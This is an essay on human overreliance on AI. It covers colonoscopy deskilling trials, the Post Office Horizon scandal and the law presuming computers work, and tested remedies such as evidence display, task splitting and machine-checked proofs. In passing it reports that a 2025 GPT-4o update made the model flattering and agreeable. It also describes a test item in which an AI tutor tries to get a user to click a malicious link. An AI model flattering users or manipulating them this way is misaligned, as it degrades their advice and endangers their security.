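In February 2026, the journal *Endoscopy* published an exchange of letters about a different feature of the Japanese results. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors had found more of the most dangerous growths when working without AI. They suggested that the tool may distract doctors with tiny, mostly harmless growths. If so, a doctor's detection rate could rise while she missed more cancers.

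In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team confirmed the difference. High-grade adenomas, the kind closest to becoming cancer, made up 4.6% of findings without the tool and 3.0% with it, and invasive cancers made up 1.8% and 0.7%. But the two groups had the same number of patients and nearly equal numbers of high-grade adenomas, 79 without the tool and 72 with it. The percentages appear to be shares of all growths found, so the many extra small growths found with the tool would have lowered them. The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss, with 31 found without the tool and 16 with it.

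The team replied that these cancers averaged about two centimetres across, too large for a doctor to overlook easily, so the patients probably differed in ways the matching missed. They agreed that nobody yet knows whether AI-assisted colonoscopy prevents more cancers. The exchange leaves the finding on deskilling intact but raises doubts about what the detection rate measures.

A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), took the tool away completely. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The trial counted examinations that found a growth of at least five millimetres, instead of adenomas.

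| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors also gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some harm.

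Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were using AI on other days during the same months, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. A habit of looking less carefully could fade once the tool is gone for good. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the tool while they had it. Perhaps they never relied on it much, so giving it up had little effect on them.

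### The less tested links

Together, these studies give good evidence that delegation can make people perform worse a few minutes later, and mixed evidence about its effect on experienced professionals over months. There is less evidence for the rest of the loop.

Weaker skill should lower the catch rate, but none of these experiments measured this directly. Shen and Tamkin tested debugging in a quiz but did not ask people to review faulty AI-written code. In Shaw and Nave's pooled data, people who scored higher on a reasoning test followed fewer of the chatbot's errors, but this compares different people and does not show what happens when one person's skill declines.

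Less skilled people also seem to delegate more. Shen and Tamkin cite a semester-long study of a programming course in which weaker students were more likely to ask AI for help. This could reflect good judgement, since those students had the most to gain.

Liu and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test in longer studies, that reliance on chatbots may reinforce itself. When a chatbot finishes a task in seconds, people may start to expect tasks to take seconds, so working without one feels slower and harder than it used to. Delegating one task would then make delegating the next more attractive. People who seldom work alone may also lose track of what they can do themselves.

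Following the whole loop would require repeatedly measuring the same people's unaided skill, their ability to catch errors and how much they delegate. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this information is scarce. AI companies have usage records for enormous numbers of people, but these mostly show people using skills they already have. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. The paper stresses that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

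### Dependence on the supplier

People can depend on a system even if their skills are intact. A firm that has cut its claims department from ten people to four can't go back to manual work, however well the four remember it. Most users of AI also get it from a company that can change or withdraw it. On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT was partly unavailable around the world for much of the day. An outage like this affects all users at once, so a colleague who uses the same tool can't step in.

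An update can change a system without changing its name or appearance, so users may not notice it as they would an outage. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it became markedly more flattering and more likely to agree with users. The company began to reverse the update three days later. In the meantime, someone who had learned to trust its comments on her business plans would have received worse advice that was more pleasant to read.

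Updates that improve a system can also leave its users less able to catch its errors. Suppose a translator has found that her assistant often gets dates wrong but never names, so she checks only the dates. If a new version gets all the dates right but occasionally changes a name, it may make half as many errors, but she will catch none of them. The update has made her knowledge of where the tool fails obsolete, so she has lost a skill even though she has forgotten nothing.

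Companies also withdraw models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Many users complained, some because they had built their work around the older model and others because they were attached to it. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Complaints show that people minded losing a system, but not how much worse they worked without it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of a group of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When it was taken away, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is deskilling in the strict sense, because they had once known the work. However, the study covered a single group, and the software was conventional,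 from before the era of chatbots.

The experiments by Liu and colleagues also resemble an outage, since the chatbot disappeared without warning. In the more reliable of their fractions experiments, the share of remaining problems solved was 6 percentage points lower among people who lost the chatbot than among people who had never had it. No one has shown that an outage at work has an effect of that size.

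### When losing a skill is a fair price

Most people who own a calculator are worse at long division than their grandparents were, and few regret it. People have limited time to practise, and it may not be worth spending much of it on a skill that a cheap machine performs better. In the earlier example, the insurance assessor gets 90.2% of claims right with her system and 70% without it. Even if the system were unavailable for a quarter of her claims, she would still get about 85% right overall, the same as when she worked alone.

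Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports a similar argument from the surgeon Nabil Chehade. He used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen and repair the problem if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the patient up, because the technology has advanced.

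This reasoning fails if the tool may be missing when someone urgently needs it. In her sum, the assessor counts every claim as equally important and assumes that the system is no more likely to fail on a bad day than on a good one. On Flight 447, the ice that made the autopilot disconnect also made the plane harder to fly by hand. A pilot in flight or a surgeon in the middle of an operation can't wait for a system to come back, as an assessor often can. Eric Poon, a health information officer at Duke Health, said at the conference where Chehade spoke that when AI is not available, "everybody is uncomfortable".

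Losing a skill also matters when people need it to check the tool. Calculators are so rarely wrong that users mainly need to catch their own typing mistakes, and a rough estimate is enough for that. Someone who has forgotten long division can still see that 412 divided by 4 is not 1,030. AI-written code is wrong more often and in less obvious ways, and the people in Shen and Tamkin's study who learned least about debugging would have trouble finding the errors. Programmers may not need to write all their code by hand to stay able to review it, just as people don't need long division to estimate, but a programmer who never learned the underlying ideas will struggle to review code.

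Children have another reason to learn some skills that machines perform better. Liu and colleagues argue that a pupil who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even if she never has to add fractions by hand again. An adult who lets the same skill fade has already had its help in learning algebra.

Sometimes one person can reasonably go without a skill that their profession needs to keep. A surgeon who can't perform an open operation can call a colleague who can, as long as some colleagues still learn how. If every trainee reasonably chooses not to learn it, there will eventually be nobody to call. Bainbridge saw the same danger in control rooms.

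## When it is reasonable to trust a system one cannot check

A surgeon who can't perform an open operation may call in a colleague who can. He may not be able to judge how well she does it, but he can still have good reason to trust her. People trust mechanics and accountants in the same way, and most of what they know comes from others whose evidence they have never seen. If that is reasonable, it may also be reasonable to trust a computing system without checking its answers.

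### Relying on experts

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985) defended this kind of trust in *Epistemic Dependence*. He begins with things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. Instead, he often has good reason to believe that someone else has good reasons. For example, he may know that a researcher has studied lung cancer for years. Knowing this gives him reason to trust the researcher but adds no evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, so a chain of trust must end with someone who has that evidence.

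Hardwig goes further and argues that a layman should usually defer even when he disagrees. He can raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is a good one. A patient who doubts a diagnosis can ask another doctor, but then he is relying on a second expert. If he reads up on the disease and diagnoses himself, he will probably do worse. Hardwig calls it a "romantic ideal" to think for oneself about everything, and says that doing so leads to cruder and less reliable beliefs.

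Experts depend on each other too. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data. No one person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence, or only the team as a whole knows the result.

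He allows that a layman can reasonably refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, won't admit a mistake or is covering for colleagues. Other experts need to worry less about the expert's motives because they can test her arguments. They can do this only if they keep judging for themselves, as Dellsén's *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* argues they should.

### Opaque computations

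Hardwig's chain ends with people who have the evidence, but when a computer does the work, there may be no such person. A meteorologist knows the equations behind a weather forecast and can look up the measurements, but nobody could follow the trillions of calculations that lead from the measurements to the forecast.

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys called this condition "epistemic opacity". He defined a process as opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know everything about it that bears on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque to her if, given her nature, she could never know all of this. A forecast is essentially opaque to everyone because no one lives long enough to work through it. A shop's accounting program may be opaque to the shopkeeper only because the supplier won't show him the code. Engineers can read every number inside a language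 model but can't say what most of them contribute to an answer, and how far research can change that is an open question.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that people can gain knowledge from computer simulations even though the simulations are opaque. Their theory, "computational reliabilism", holds that a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning it produces true results most of the time, even if she cannot follow its steps. Doctors trusted aspirin on similar grounds for about seventy years before pharmacologists discovered, in 1971, how it relieves pain.

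Durán and Formanek describe four sources of reliability for a simulation, and a good record is only one of them. Scientists can also verify that a program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against measurements. They can test whether different models of the same thing give similar results, and draw on the knowledge of the experts who build and use the simulation. Durán and Formanek think the argument extends to other uses of computers if suitable methods exist for establishing reliability. An office that has used a chatbot for a year without complaints has some record, but it has none of the other three sources.

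### What a record can leave out

A record supports trust only in cases like those it covers. Suppose a firm's program has translated 10,000 contracts without a mistake, but only ten of them concerned shipping. If the contracts were a fair sample, the firm can be 95% confident that the overall error rate is below 0.03%. For shipping contracts alone, the upper limit is 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)), and this is the relevant figure for a client with a shipping contract. The firm can break its record down by type of contract, but it has to know which differences matter, and a language model may fail because of differences between contracts that no human translator would notice.

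An update can also make a system's track record out of date, because the record belongs to the version that was replaced. The supplier can run the old tests on the new version, which restores the grounds for trust only in what those tests cover. People change too, as when a surgeon takes up a new technique, but her patients can at least ask how often she has used it.

The record may also be wrong, since it can include only the errors that users notice. It will be even more misleading if the people who keep it blame those errors on the users.

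Defenders of trust can reply that human experts' records have the same gaps, since few patients know how often their surgeon's operations go wrong. Refusing to trust a system also means relying on something else, often one's own guess. Hardwig similarly argues that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than a layman's. A traveller who must choose a train before the doors close can reasonably follow an app that is usually right.

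The reply is weaker when a person can decline to decide, or when the law tells her what to do if she is unsure. A criminal court that doubts a figure can acquit without replacing it with its own estimate.

### Questioning and accountability

An expert can answer questions. When a barrister asks an accountant how she arrived at a figure, the accountant may contradict herself or realise that the case is unlike those she knows. She could also lose her licence, or go to prison if she lies, whereas a program faces no such penalties.

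Hardwig, however, thinks that a layman's questions expose only the most obvious quacks. A user can also question a chatbot, but its explanation may not describe how it produced the answer. People misreport their own reasoning too. Questioning an expert, such as an accountant, is most useful when another expert in the field is there to understand the answers. Similarly, a system's inability to explain itself may matter less if independent specialists can examine it and the records of its faults.

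People can also hold the company behind a system to account, as the tribunal did with Air Canada over its chatbot's advice. The customer could compare that advice with the airline's website, but someone who suspects an accounting program has a hidden fault usually has nothing to compare its output with, and the company may hold the only evidence.

### Tools as part of the mind

People normally use their memory without asking whether they are justified in trusting it. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that some tools play the same role as memory and should count as part of their users' minds. In one example, Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art and remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries. They argue that Otto already believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked,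 just as Inga did before she recalled it.

The Brains Blog's *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* quotes four features that distinguish Otto's notebook from a shopping list at the back of a drawer. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information in it, he automatically endorses what he finds, and he wrote the information down because he had already endorsed it.

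The third feature also lets errors through, because the more completely a tool meets this condition, the less its user checks it. If someone changed the address in the notebook to 63rd Street, Otto would go there. If he looked up every address elsewhere before setting out, he would catch the change, but the notebook would then be more like an ordinary reference book.

Biological memory has the same weakness, since people also act on false memories without checking them. But a faint memory often feels uncertain, while a neatly written wrong address looks correct. A company can also change a chatbot overnight, which it cannot do to a person's memories.

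Chatbots also lack the fourth feature. Otto had once accepted everything in his notebook, but a chatbot's user may be seeing an answer for the first time. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this feature was necessary. If it isn't, a constantly used chatbot could qualify as part of someone's mind while producing claims that person has never considered.

The link between trusting something and its being part of the mind may be looser than this suggests. A post on The Brains Blog describes an imaginary man, Dotto, who never trusts the names he recalls when he sees people's faces, although they are always right. His memory is presumably still part of his mind. If so, people could make a tool part of their thinking and still doubt its output, though Dotto's doubts would only waste his time.

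### How Horizon created shortfalls

The British Post Office's Horizon system shows what can happen when institutions trust a system that the people it harms can't check. Horizon, supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, began replacing paper accounts in post offices in 1999. Most branches were run by subpostmasters, who were self-employed and often also local shopkeepers.

Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. The subpostmaster counted what was there, and if the count was lower, the branch had a shortfall. A software fault that raised the calculated figure therefore made money appear to be missing when none was. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, a subpostmistress was recording the transfer of £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch when her screen froze. Each time she pressed Enter, Horizon recorded the cash again, reaching a total of £32,000, so she appeared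 to be £24,000 short.

The Post Office generally treated shortfalls as debts that subpostmasters had to repay. Many paid from their savings to keep their branches. The accounts then balanced, and an outsider could have taken them as evidence that Horizon worked.

Others faced prosecution, often by the Post Office, which brought its own criminal cases in England and Wales. In its 2025 paper *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, the Ministry of Justice says "hundreds" of subpostmasters were wrongly convicted. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) puts the reported number of convictions for theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 at more than 900, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years.

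Convictions therefore rose from about eight a year to more than fifty. Someone who trusted Horizon could attribute the rise to the new system catching thieves whom paper accounts had missed, but false shortfalls produced by the software would also explain it. The Post Office had reason to investigate both explanations.

Even a very accurate system could have produced many false accusations. Suppose 12,000 branches close their accounts every month, making 144,000 sets of accounts a year, and eight subpostmasters a year steal, each leaving one shortfall.

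| Accounts without a false shortfall | False shortfalls a year | Real thefts a year | Share of shortfalls that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 144 | 8 | 95% |
| 99.99% | 14 | 8 | 64% |
| 99.999% | 1.4 | 8 | 15% |

These figures are only an illustration, since nobody knows how many subpostmasters stole, but they show why a good general record was the wrong evidence for a court to rely on. A system could be right about 99.99% of accounts and still be wrong about most of the shortfalls, because investigators looked only at branches with shortfalls, where the system's errors would be concentrated.

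### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer document in court to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section without replacing it. Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have followed a principle that the Ministry of Justice sums up as "the computer is always right", presuming that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

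In theory, the defendant only has to show that the software may not have been working properly, and the prosecution must then prove that it was. But a subpostmaster could see only her own screen and receipts, and the evidence that would have raised a doubt was in Fujitsu's fault records.

Seema Misra, who ran a post office in Surrey, tried to challenge Horizon when the Post Office prosecuted her for stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more data from the system and were refused much of it. A jury convicted her in 2010, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Post Office had earlier sued Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, for about £25,000. He had rung its helpline 91 times about his accounts. He represented himself and lost, and the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

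It is harder to say how much the presumption itself was to blame. Probable Futures, an academic project on AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that the presumption had led to miscarriages of justice. But in Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, the journalist Nick Wallis writes that, as far as he knows, nobody ever quoted it in a subpostmaster's case. Its influence may have been indirect, because if nobody has to prove that a computer works, prosecutors have little reason to look for faults and a defendant has to find them herself.

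In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, and blamed the Post Office's conduct. It found that the Post Office had treated a shortfall on an unreliable system as a proven loss, and had acted as if the accused had to show that there was no loss. A prosecutor could have done the same under section 69 by assuring the court that the system worked, unless someone had tested that assurance.

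### How known faults stayed hidden

Fujitsu's support staff kept a Known Error Log, a database of Horizon's problems and how to deal with them. In 2010 they found a fault that made shortfalls and surpluses vanish from the screens of about 60 branches while leaving them in the Post Office's central records. The notes of a meeting between Fujitsu and Post Office staff include a warning that news of the fault could affect court cases where branches were disputing Horizon's data. This was shortly before Misra's trial, and her lawyers did not learn of the fault.

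The Post Office also wrongly insisted for years that nobody could alter a branch's accounts from outside. Some Fujitsu staff could do so without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned it that a Fujitsu engineer had given expert evidence for the prosecution without telling the courts about faults he knew of. The Post Office did not pass this warning on to the people convicted with the help of the engineer's evidence.

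These facts fall under Hardwig's exceptions. Fujitsu had a contract to protect, and the Post Office was the supposed victim, the prosecutor and the owner of the system. Jurors would have had good reason not to defer to the engineer if they had known about the error log and the meeting. They did not know, so by Hardwig's standard many of them may have been reasonable to trust him.

Computational reliabilism is harsher, because it makes justification depend on whether the system is in fact reliable. A juror who believed Horizon's figures was unjustified if the system often produced false shortfalls, however careful she had been. This is a fair description of what went wrong, but she could not have used it at the time, because someone who trusts a reliable system may have exactly the same evidence as someone who trusts a faulty one with a clean record.

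### The 2019 judgment

Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, led 555 claimants in a civil case against the Post Office at the High Court. Together, and with outside funding, they could afford an investigation that a single defendant could not. They obtained many thousands of Fujitsu's fault reports and the Known Error Log, which the Post Office had resisted handing over. An IT expert for each side then analysed the records.

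In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that faults in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times. He found that the original version, used until 2010, was "not remotely robust" and that its replacement was only slightly better. He found the version introduced in 2017 far more reliable, so a court could not have used a good record for that version to assess the accounts from 2005.

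After the judgment, Horizon was no easier for a subpostmaster to understand, but people with the necessary skill and no reason to protect the system had now read the fault records. Horizon's opacity had never been essential in Humphreys's sense, because Fujitsu's engineers could investigate individual faults and often did.

The judgment could not establish which subpostmasters, if any, had stolen. In May 2024 Parliament quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met set conditions, without examining each case. Ministers accepted that this might clear some guilty people. Scotland passed a similar law.

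### The inquiry and the law

A public inquiry chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report, on the harm done and the compensation schemes, in July 2025. It found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that its data was always accurate. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) has tracked the inquiry's recommendations since March 2026 and was last updated in October.

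Compensation was still incomplete in June 2026, when a parliamentary committee urged ministers to clear one scheme's remaining claims by the end of the year (Morning Star, *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*). The 2024 law also left out about 100 people prosecuted by the government's benefits department (Computer Weekly, *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews*, 2026). The government announced a review of those cases in February 2025 but had still not appointed a reviewer by 26 November 2026, according to a motion tabled in the UK Parliament that day (*Prosecutions of postmasters review*, 2026).

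The presumption about computers has remained in place since the scandal. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on it, suggesting that any reform should cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed abolishing the presumption. Under her amendment, a court could still admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, but would have to be satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable.

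According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), she withdrew the amendment after the minister offered to deal with the problem through court rules instead. In May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved draft changes on computer hearsay for consultation with the peers involved. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) also record its concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer was working. The *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made in June and mostly in force since 5 October, do not change the hearsay rules.

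The committee's concern is reasonable, because almost every prosecution now involves computer records and most of those records are undisputed. But Chakrabarti's amendment would have required proof only after a reasonable challenge. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters since before the 2019 judgment, told the Lords that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and that their criminal courts still function.

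A defendant would still need some grounds for a challenge, whichever side then had to prove its case. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a computer error could make her case without proper access to the system, as Parallel Parliament records. The subpostmasters had no such access until a court ordered the Post Office to provide it. A defendant facing evidence from an AI system might get full access and still find that nobody on either side could explain how the system reached its answer.

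## What reduces the risks, and by how much

A user who cannot find out how a system reached its answer can still change what she does with it. She might work out her own answer first, ask to see the evidence, or have a program do the checking. Remedies like these change how often she corrects the system's wrong answers (the catch rate) and spoils its right ones (the spoil rate). If *e* is again the system's error rate,

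gain in accuracy = e × (rise in catch rate) − (1 − e) × (rise in spoil rate)

Suppose a remedy adds 20 percentage points to the share of a system's wrong answers that people correct. If the system gets 10% of answers wrong, the remedy improves accuracy as long as the share of right answers that people change to wrong ones rises by less than 2.2 points. If the system gets only 2% wrong, the limit is 0.4 points.

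Remedies also take time. Thirty extra seconds per answer adds more than eight hours to a thousand answers. Spending that time finds 20 more errors with the first system, at 25 minutes each, but only four with the second, at about two hours each. Two hours is little time to spend finding an error in a drug dose, but a long time to spend finding a typing mistake.

Pay and immediate feedback improved both rates in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, but an employer can give such feedback only if it already knows which answers are wrong, and then it has little need for staff to check them.

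### Thinking before accepting an answer

"Cognitive forcing" makes people think before they accept an answer, as when doctors sometimes have to name a second possible diagnosis before they settle on the first. Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 paper that much later work builds on. They made people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, wait for it, or ask for it. People followed wrong advice less often than when they simply saw the recommendation with an explanation, but they tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

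A user who reaches her own answer before seeing the system's can see where the two differ. But she has to do the whole task herself, which removes most of the reason for delegating it, so people are unlikely to use this method for something as long as a twenty-page report.

A less demanding version asks users a question before they accept the AI's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people, who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans had a deliberate flaw, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group had to say what a step in the plan assumed. Another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". The researchers read everyone's comments to see who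 had noticed the flaws and who had objected to sound work.

People who had to identify assumptions missed the fewest flaws and wrongly rejected the fewest sound drafts. But the difference in missed flaws was statistically significant only against the "what if" group, and the published statistics imply that this gap was at most about 20 percentage points. No group did significantly better than people who just clicked "Proceed".

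A second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, found the opposite, with the odds of an accurate comment less than half as high with the assumptions question as with no question. It puts the four groups in exactly the reverse order and shows people as more accurate on the flawed tasks, where the simple averages show them as less accurate. Both reversals would appear if someone had swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate comments, in which case the question would have more than doubled the odds of an accurate comment. The published results do not show whether the question helped or harmed accuracy.

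The questions did not noticeably increase the effort people reported. People rated the two questions together as the most helpful, but the group that got both was not the most accurate, so a company that chose a design by asking its users might choose badly. In separate interviews, one participant had skimmed a draft without knowing how to begin checking it. Prompted by the assumptions question, the participant went back to a step in the plan that relied on information the source did not contain.

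Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, tried a gentler way to prompt reflection, using an editor that shows writers how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestion. It seemed to make people more aware of what they had borrowed, but only four people tested it. Writers who know they copied a sentence can still fail to notice that it is false.

### Explanations and evidence

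Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, although one might expect a bad explanation to expose a wrong answer.

Explanations can raise overall accuracy even when they lead a reviewer to catch fewer errors. Suppose a system gets 10% of answers wrong, and explanations lower the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects from 50% to 40% and the share of right answers she spoils from 10% to 5%. In a thousand answers, she corrects 10 fewer errors but spoils 45 fewer right answers. The results are more accurate overall, but the reviewer is less useful as a safeguard, and the explanations do more harm than good if those 10 errors are the dangerous ones.

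Evidence may work differently from explanations because it gives people something to check the answer against. Welzel and Vincent describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which links to sources, unlike explanations, helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. They also describe a finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues that explanations reduce overreliance if they make checking the answer easier than doing the task from scratch. For example, an explanation that marks the route through a maze can make checking easier because anyone can see whether the line crosses a wall.

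Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims to assess, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict of true or false and a percentage showing how certain it was. Half of the verdicts were wrong. People could open two documents on the same screen, and had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also got reasons for the verdict, another got reasons for how certain the system was, and a third got no explanation.

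| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 83% |

The differences in how often people used the system's verdicts could all be due to chance. The main effect of explanations was that people opened fewer documents while doing about as well. Explanations might therefore save time, but they did not clearly make anyone better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. People also used the verdicts more often when the system's certainty was high, although the researchers had arranged for the system to be wrong equally often at high and low certainty.

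Everyone in the experiment had the documents, so it did not measure how much the evidence itself helped, but it shows that people will look at evidence if looking is easy. About two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. In early trials of the task, people read the documents so closely that they ignored the AI, so the researchers added the time limit and changed the question to draw attention back to the AI.

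Caution also led to needless checks. Across the three groups, people caught 64% of the wrong verdicts by choosing to do more research, but they also chose to research 27% of the right ones. At these rates, they would make nearly four needless checks for every error they caught if the system was wrong 10% of the time, and about twenty if it was wrong 2% of the time.

Another option is to show people the evidence but not the model's verdict. Shi and colleagues cite research by Jain and colleagues in which this helped people rely on the model more appropriately in fact-checking tasks. That research also combined people's answers with the model's. The combined answers were right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the model alone and 80.6% for people alone, so the combination made about one-eighth fewer errors than the model alone.

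### Splitting a task into parts

A model can also divide a question into parts and leave people to answer those on which its confidence is low. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine parts, answered them and gave a confidence level for each answer. People had to answer the parts on which its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total, and could change its answers to the others. The model then assembled the final answer.

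Xu and colleagues compared splitting the question with showing people the model's two most likely answers to the whole question. On 122 questions the model was unsure about, seeing the two answers raised people's accuracy by 17 points where the model was right but by only 5 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Splitting the question did not produce this imbalance, which Xu and colleagues took as a sign of less overreliance. In the later study by Shi and colleagues, splitting was associated with far fewer corrections.

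| Accuracy | Without help | With the task split |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 study, model right | 43.5% | 35.8% |
| May 2026 study, model wrong | 19.3% | 20.5% |
| October 2026 study, model right | about 78% | about 89% |
| October 2026 study, model wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Neither change in the May study was significant, and one kind of failure accounts for much of the fall in accuracy on questions the model got right alone. Seventeen of the questions asked whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one conversation, a tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link while they talked about gardening. The model split the conversation into ten questions on topics such as weeds and keeping cats away, none about the tutor's behaviour. With the task split, all seventeen final answers were wrong, although the model alone had got fourteen right.

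Without those seventeen questions, the published figures imply that splitting raised accuracy from between 35% and 45% to about 52% where the model was right, and from between 16% and 20% to about 21% where it was wrong. Splitting therefore again seems to have helped more where the model was right, though the numbers are small.

People also had different amounts to do in the studies. In the May study, they had to answer nearly two parts per question on average. On the largest set of questions in the October study, which tested cultural knowledge, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people mostly reviewed its answers, as they would have without the split. Xu and colleagues suggest that their participants relied less on the model because they did not see its answers, but they describe a screen that showed those answers.

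The May study also had fewer corrections that could be lost, because people were right on only 19% of the questions the model got wrong, compared with 36% in October. The model had low confidence on every May question, while in October it got many questions wrong with high confidence and presented those wrong answers as suggestions.

One example from the October study shows how splitting a question into parts can steer people. The task was to choose the better of two replies to someone worried about how streaming had changed art. Three people working alone all chose the reply the original user had preferred. Three others saw the question split into parts, with filled-in answers that favoured the other reply, and all chose that one. The second group took 57 to 347 seconds, compared with 27 to 80 seconds for those working alone, so to an employer they would have looked as if they were thinking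 carefully.

Splitting a task into parts worked best when people could look up each part separately. On 20 factual questions that required several searches, the majority answer was right 55% of the time with the task split and 45% without. On 12 graduate-level science questions, where the parts depended on one another, the majority answer was right 8% of the time with the task split and 50% without.

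### Sending only the doubtful answers to a person

A firm could save time by having people review only the answers in which the system has low confidence. This works only if the system's confidence is lower on the answers that it gets wrong and a person would get right.

Xu and colleagues tested rules that use confidence to choose between a model's answer and a person's. On 952 questions, GPT-5-mini alone got 68.9% right and people got 49.9%. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored 77.8%. The best confidence rule scored 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on 85 questions, but the rule sent only nine of these to people. The model's average confidence on the other 76 was 70%, so they didn't stand out as doubtful. On questions about suspicious assistants, the model's confidence was no better than chance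 at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Shi and colleagues had no more success with newer models. They tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and other settings, and even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the human or the model alone, whichever was better. A firm that reviews only low-confidence answers will save time, but it should also check a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

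### Proofs that a machine can check

A program can take over the checking entirely if someone can state exactly what counts as correct. Mathematicians do this with Lean, a language for writing proofs. A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem, and a proof. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, no matter how long the proof is or whether a mathematician or an AI wrote it.

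Lean's kernel, the part of the software that checks proofs, catches practically every invalid step, and its catch rate does not fall when errors become rare. Unlike a second language model, it does not share the misconceptions of the model that wrote the proof. It rejects sound arguments that skip steps, but the author can fill in the missing steps. Most of the effort goes into writing the proof in Lean, which AI can now do even for very hard theorems.

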